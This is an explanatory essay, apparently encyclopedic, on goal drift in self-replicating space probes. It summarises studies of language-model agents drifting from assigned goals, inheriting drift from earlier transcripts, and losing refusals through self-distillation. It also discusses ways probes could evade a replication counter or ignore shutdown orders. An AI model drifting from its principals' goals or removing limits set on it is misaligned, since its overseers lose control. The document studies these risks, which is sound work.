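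A better reply is that control doesn't have to be complete. Most side effects of a machine, such as the exact pattern of heat from a chip, have no bearing on its goals. As with worn tools, the machine only has to correct drift faster than drift builds up. Supporters accept that the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is needed, but nobody has measured either for a machine of this kind.

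Frequent resets would also leave few of the inherited differences that selection needs. But the argument is stronger for probes than for an institution on Earth, because a lineage that has been alone in its star system for 10,000 years has no neighbour to notice what its own checks miss. If the critics were right, an originator would have a strong reason not to launch, because its descendants would end up caring only about spreading. The lineages would all drift in the same direction, but they could still become rivals because they would want the same territory.

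### What present AI systems do

Since 2025, researchers have measured goal drift in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, working as agents that use tools over many steps. These agents are very different from self-replicating probes. They take their goals from a few paragraphs of instructions, work for hours rather than millennia, and don't build their own successors. Nobody designed them to keep a goal for longer than a job lasts. The experiments can show how drift might happen, but not how often it would happen in a probe.

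Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed them to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit. The models then received emails and news articles that promoted a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, but contained no order to switch. The researchers measured the share of its budget that each model invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, both with and without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a drift score of 0.2, and each result was the average of 20 pairs of runs.

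When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the models that this was their only goal and to ignore the other completely removed nearly all of the drift. The original instruction stayed in the model's context, word for word, throughout every run. The models' behaviour therefore drifted even though the goal was separate from the rest of the system.

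In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily, for up to 64 steps, as a means to cutting emissions, and then switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The models were generally worse at undoing earlier choices than at making correct new ones.

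To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They concluded that models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their own record, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A probe that had to stop mining a moon after a thousand years would face a similar test.

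Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Over 30 steps under pressure, only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, showed more than minor drift. They then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Models that reason before they answer generally resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal consistently. After pursuing a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned in full to its original goal.

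Inheritance was weaker in a second simulation, in which the models ordered a queue of emergency patients and had to put insured ones first. After taking over a run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund.

These results suggest that drift could also pass between generations of probes through the records they hand down. Along with a blueprint, a parent would probably give its offspring maps, ore surveys and a record of what it had decided and why. An offspring with a perfect copy of the original mind might read that record and continue pursuing its parent's drifted goals. An originator could reduce the risk by letting parents pass on facts about the world but not their past decisions, though a parent's goals may also influence which facts it records.

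Traits can even pass through data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025. In these experiments, researchers tell one model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, probes could perhaps avoid the problem by training their offspring differently. If not, an originator could not make training safe just by reading the training data.

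Self-improvement can also go wrong without any harmful data. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a model to imitate the answers it would have given with a harmless extra hint, then used the resulting model to train the next version. The first model refused harmful requests. Later versions got worse and worse at handling them, although they had learned only from safe answers.

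Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also damage its abilities. In *Break Step* (2026), five of eight models drifted slowly and the other three lost coherence within three generations. The experiment measured the quality of their text, not their goals, so the damage it found is closer to Kowald's worn tools than to a rival. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier work in which models avoided collapse when their training data kept the data from previous generations instead of replacing it.

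*SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, compares each new version with the first model rather than the previous one, so that changes between successive versions cannot hide a long-term trend. For the same reason, a probe would do better to compare its offspring with a stored copy of the first mind than with itself. The comparison would still need a good measure of goals, which present research lacks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews several proposed measures of goal drift and describes them as early and non-standardised.

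The newest agents do better on long tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games. Each run took about a thousand calls to the model, and the system condensed the agent's record of its work several times. None of the agents drifted from its task. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol's score for following its first plan fell from 100 per cent at the start to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter of the run, while its score for keeping to the goal stayed at 100 per cent. Most of the work outside the plan was on approved additions that came after the agent wrote the plan. A probe would also have good reasons to depart from its first plan, but far from home it could get timely approval only from the minds it carried.

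## Limited replication as a middle course (2022 to 2026)

An originator that cannot rule out drift could limit how many times its probes copy themselves, or send out only a few, accepting a smaller share of the galaxy to reduce the chance of creating a rival. Benford's "spheres of self-interest" were an early version of this idea, but they relied on an instruction that a copying error could change. More recent proposals try to build the limit into the machine or explain why an AI would choose it.

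### A counter that runs out

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, borrowed a mechanism from human cells. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, which is called the Hayflick limit. Each end of a chromosome has a telomere, a long stretch of repeated DNA that carries no instructions. The cell cannot copy the tip, so the telomere loses 50 to 200 letters at each division. When it becomes too short, the cell stops dividing.

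Ellery's equivalent, which he explained in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, is a row of blank memory cells attached to the blueprint. The copier starts one cell further along each time, so every generation loses a cell, and the designer sets the number of generations by choosing the length of the row. Once the blank cells are gone, further copying cuts into the real instructions. The limit therefore doesn't depend on a probe obeying an order to stop.

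Unlike a cell, which divides into two daughters, a probe still exists after it copies itself. If it kept its full tail, it could go on making first-generation copies for ever. In Ellery's design, the parent therefore removes one blank cell from its own tail before it builds an offspring with the same shortened tail and copies the blueprint into it. A second counter makes the parent build two offspring in each round, after which all three have tails of the same length.

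If each probe makes r offspring per round, the population after i rounds is (1 + r)ⁱ. With two offspring it triples every round, reaching 1.6 million after 13 rounds and 282 billion after 24. Ellery's figure of 424 billion is the sum of the populations after every round, so it counts older probes repeatedly. According to Ellery's editorial in the same journal issue, 24 generations are enough to colonise the galaxy in about a million years.

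As with the 37 doublings counted earlier, there would be enough probes for every star, but the probes could not reach most stars. The editorial puts neighbouring stars about 5 light years apart, so 24 hops cover at most 120 light years, and roughly 20,000 stars lie within that distance.

| Blank cells in the tail | Reach with 5-light-year hops | Reach with 20-light-year hops | Reach with 100-light-year hops | Most machines the tail allows |
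|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 light years | 260 | 1,300 | 1.6 million |
| 24 | 120 | 480 | 2,400 | 282 billion |
| 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7 × 10²³ |
| 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 10⁹⁵ |

A short tail is a good answer to the runaway replication that Sagan and Newman feared. Ellery reports that the probes in their scenario would number about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations. If probes of Tipler's size had 24 blank cells and all stayed in our solar system, they would use up about one part in 20,000 of the asteroid belt. With 34 cells, they could use up all of it. If a probe needs 200 cells to reach Benford's boundary in short hops, a tail that long still limits how far the probes can spread but permits more probes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

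Longer hops and direct launches from home avoid this problem because each probe then needs only enough cells to build up industry around one star. A short tail also limits the number of copies. If one copy in a billion is faulty and each star takes one copy, the chance of producing any faulty probe while filling the 120-light-year region is about one in 50,000.

### How a lineage could lose its counter

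Ellery thinks the second counter is the weak point. If it sticks, a parent never finishes its round and keeps building offspring without shortening its tail again, a fault he compares to cancer. The tail would still shorten from parent to child, so the faulty lineage could not travel further than a sound one, but if the offspring inherited the fault, their numbers could become enormous.

As a last layer of protection, Ellery adds a stored computer virus that activates when a parent begins a third offspring in one round. He prefers a virus that retrains the machine's neural networks to do nothing except output their own settings, which would leave the machine unable to build anything. He first considered having the virus set every connection in the networks to zero, so that any circuit built afterwards would have severed links, but thin metal whiskers can grow across gaps in electronics and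 might reconnect them.

The tail itself can fail too. Cells have an enzyme, telomerase, that lengthens telomeres, and most tissues switch it off. Nearly all human cancers get around the limit. According to *Cellular replication limits in the Luria-Delbrück mutation model* (2015), about 90 per cent do so by making large amounts of telomerase and the other 10 per cent by a different route. Those percentages cover only the tumours that got past the limit, not the abnormal cells it stopped. The same paper points out that the limit protects the body in two ways, by capping the size of each family of cells and by reducing the number of divisions in which mutations can arise.

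A probe has no telomerase to switch back on, but its tail is made of the same memory cells as its blueprint, so every probe can already make more of them. A fault that adds a cell in each round, or stops the parent removing one, would be enough to defeat the limit. While the tail lasts, the fault gives its carriers no advantage, because they copy themselves no faster than their relatives. Once the tail runs out, selection favours the fault very strongly, because the relatives stop copying and every new probe descends from the carriers. The originator therefore has to rely on no such fault arising in the number of copies it allows, which is a reason to keep the tail short.

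An intelligent probe could also remove the limit on purpose. If it inherits an ambitious goal, such as using as many star systems as possible, the counter would hinder that goal, and a faithful probe would have as much reason to lengthen its tail as a drifted one. To prevent this, the originator would have to make the limit part of the goal. Ellery's machines avoid the problem because they run on neural networks with fixed connections and cannot redesign themselves. He also proposes storing the blueprint in magnetic core memory, which uses tiny magnetised rings and resists radiation well. In the 1960s it held about a million bits per cubic metre. At that density, the blueprint of 10¹⁸ bits assumed earlier would fill a thousand cubic kilometres, so a probe with a sophisticated mind would need much more compact storage.

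### Quiet expansion

Ellery's limit is a safety measure for engineers to impose. Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), argues that an AI managing a civilisation's affairs would choose limited replication for itself. Ivliev is an independent researcher in Vienna with a doctorate in mathematical economics. He posted the paper on 11 June 2026 and has submitted it to *Acta Astronautica*, according to the abstract.

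Ivliev was replying to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who had suggested in May that civilisations will let AI make their large decisions, and that a rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that prestige is no reason to expand but thinks the AI would still want backups. A civilisation in one planetary system can lose everything in a single disaster, and a few small probes carrying its knowledge, genomes and machine designs would insure against that.

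The argument concerns civilisations past a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, where AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses we are 50 to 200 years from it. Such a civilisation would need very little of its resources for the probes. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a square kilometre of solar collector near the Earth's orbit would gather in about nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years.

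Ivliev states the case for launching as an inequality. Using h, as before, for the chance of a disaster at home, it reads

hV > c

where V is the value the civilisation puts on its survival and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any h will do. But the inequality leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. With the expected loss pL from the earlier model of the launch decision, the condition becomes hV > c + pL. If the rival would destroy the originator's home, this comes down to the survival rule again, and p has to be below h. However cheap the probes are, the case for sending them still depends on how safe they are.

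Ivliev deals with that danger by limiting replication. Each successful probe would make two or three others from local material, auditors would check the copying, and the civilisation could shut down any probe. He expects between a million and a billion probes within a few million years and calls this "bounded growth, not infectious replication". But if 10,000 probes and all their descendants make two each, the newest generation passes a billion after 17 rounds, and the limit on copies per probe would not stop growth there. He mentions no counter like Ellery's. Shutting probes down would also become harder with distance. A billion probes, one per system, would stretch about 10,000 light years from home, so an order would take about 10,000 years to reach the farthest ones, and a probe whose goals had changed might ignore it.

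Answering Sagan and Newman, Ivliev writes that a strategic AI would limit its replication because it would treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* calls this avoiding "grey goo", the popular name for machines that turn everything into copies of themselves. Sagan and Newman gave a biological civilisation the same fear in 1983, but Ivliev's machine adopts a milder remedy. He doesn't consider goal drift, in which a probe could obey every limit on copying while its goals changed.

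Whether the expansion stays small also depends on what the AI values. Ivliev says rationality is relative to goals, and the goals he lists are mostly survival, knowledge, observation and keeping options open. A few archives around nearby stars would serve those goals well enough. An AI that wanted as many star systems as possible would gain little by stopping after a few copies.

### Whether anyone could contain a dangerous colony

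JordanStone (2025) made a stricter argument for restraint in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, posted on 18 June 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good. JordanStone argued that spreading to other stars makes a galaxy-ending disaster "almost inevitable", because each settled system acts independently and has some chance, however small, of causing one, and these chances accumulate over systems and over time. JordanStone listed self-replicating machines among the dangers, and considered them certain to be possible and 75 per cent likely to end a galactic civilisation if released. JordanStone proposed banning interstellar travel until a system of government exists that can prevent these disasters everywhere.

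If 100 billion systems last a billion years, each system's chance of causing a disaster must stay below one in 10²⁰ per century to keep the total risk at 1 per cent. For the 20,000 systems within 120 light years, the limit is one in 20 trillion per century, which is five million times higher. A limited expansion therefore reduces this risk a great deal, though an originator that never left home would have only one system that could cause a disaster.

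The calculation treats the systems as independent, as human colonies might be. If every system runs a copy of the same mind, the copies will probably make similar choices, so the risk depends much more on whether that mind is safe than on how many copies there are. Drift would gradually make the copies more independent. JordanStone thought the most likely culprit would be someone who wanted to end suffering across the galaxy, and a lineage could arrive at such a goal without any change to its blueprint.

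One of the comments under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the listed disasters, including hostile probes, either can be defended against or rest on doubtful physics. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, posted on the same forum in April 2024, had already argued that a large number of settlements is a protection rather than a danger. If a hostile superintelligence attacked by deceiving other worlds over the radio, some would cut off communication and others might have given up modern technology. With enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for the future to remain large.

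These positions differ mainly over whether an attacker can destroy a system that is ready for it. Hanson assumed that defenders usually win, in which case the originator would lose some territory to a dangerous colony, and extra colonies would be a form of insurance. JordanStone thinks destructive technology will eventually beat any defence. The clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. JordanStone gives even odds that it is physically possible. If it is, and a colony could trigger it, every colony would add to the chance of losing everything, and keeping to a copy limit would not make a colony less dangerous.

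### Limited replication and the silence

Limited replication is harder to sustain than staying at home as an explanation of why we see nobody. Either explanation fails if one originator expands without limit, but limited replication also fails if one descendant does. If 1,000 originators each filled a sphere 1,000 light years in radius, about 10 billion probes in total would have to keep the limit. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it, about ten would lose it, and the chance that none did would be 0.005 per cent. If the spheres were 120 light years in radius, there would be only 20 million probes and about a 2 per cent chance that any lost the limit.

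Even without an escape, the Earth must lie outside every region. A region 1,000 light years in radius covers about one part in 2,500 of the galaxy's disc. If 1,000 originators were scattered at random, the Earth would have a 67 per cent chance of lying outside all their regions. With 10,000 originators, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

Ivliev lists four explanations for the silence: no civilisation near enough to reach us has crossed his threshold, civilisations expand more sparsely than he expects, their probes are here but too faint for us to notice, or some universal rule keeps them all at home. He prefers the first because it doesn't require many civilisations to behave alike. That seems reasonable, but he also says searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped, and the silence is weak evidence against small dormant probes in places nobody has searched.

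### Whether machines would agree to hold back

Universal restraint looks implausible for species because their histories and values differ, but it might be more plausible for machines. If almost any capable AI tries to preserve its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, then AIs built around different stars could all notice that distant copies might drift and decide to hold back. They would then share a reason for restraint, as Sagan and Newman expected civilisations to.

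Goal preservation alone doesn't settle the decision, which also depends on p and on what the originator wants. The five originators whose thresholds were worked out earlier all reason correctly and want to keep their goals, but they would decide differently if p were 0.5 per cent. The two that want as many systems as possible would launch, as would the one that mainly wants to survive a 1 per cent danger at home. The strongly risk-averse machine and the one guarding its 32 paperclips would not.

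Machines might well converge on an estimate of p, because the physics of copying is the same around every star, but this would restrain them only if the estimate were high. If error correction works as well as the calculations suggest, and learned drift can be prevented, they would converge on a very low p and most would launch.

The goals of AIs are less likely to converge. An AI gets its goals from whoever built or trained it, so AIs built by different species will differ as those species do. Ivliev similarly says that rational AI may sharpen differences in values. If every AI with moderate goals refrained, and on average only one originator in 1,000 wanted as much of the galaxy as it could get, the chance that a group of 1,000 originators included none of that kind would be 37 per cent.

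The argument is stronger within a single family. Probes with the same goals and the same mind have good reason to reach the same conclusion about whether to keep to a limit, which would help keep the expansion bounded. But if they reached the wrong conclusion, they would all abandon the limit together.

### What each outcome would look like from Earth

If originators never expand, we should find nothing of theirs in the solar system. An AI that stayed at home might still use most of its star's light and give off the energy as heat. Ellery describes this heat as a smooth infrared glow at 200 to 400 kelvin, which would be easy to confuse with dust around a young star. Searches with two infrared space telescopes found no such glow, but a machine of modest size would be invisible to them.

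The altered systems in a bounded region would form a cluster, so a survey that found one should find others nearby and none beyond a certain distance. The edge would blur over time because stars move past each other at tens of kilometres a second, roughly the speed of Tipler's probes. Over 10 million years, the settled systems would scatter across about 1,000 light years even if no probe made another hop.

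Local searches would be the way to find sparse, quiet probes. Ivliev suggests looking for small inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and listening for short directed signals that don't repeat. Ellery doubts that we could distinguish asteroid mining from natural processes, because a probe that has to build a complete copy of itself would leave little waste. He thinks the Moon is a better place to look, because a probe that built nuclear reactors there would have left unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. He also imagines that it might have buried something in return for the material it took, perhaps a universal constructor. Probes of this kind should all be much alike, since each is only a few generations of copying from the first.

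Competing lineages would be the easiest to detect. Some of them should have reached us long ago, and neighbouring systems would contain machinery that served different purposes, perhaps with empty strips between territories. Evidence that one family had split would have to include an inherited trait, such as the same arbitrary code for storing blueprints in probes that pursue different ends. Variety alone would not be enough, because unrelated civilisations would also build different machines.
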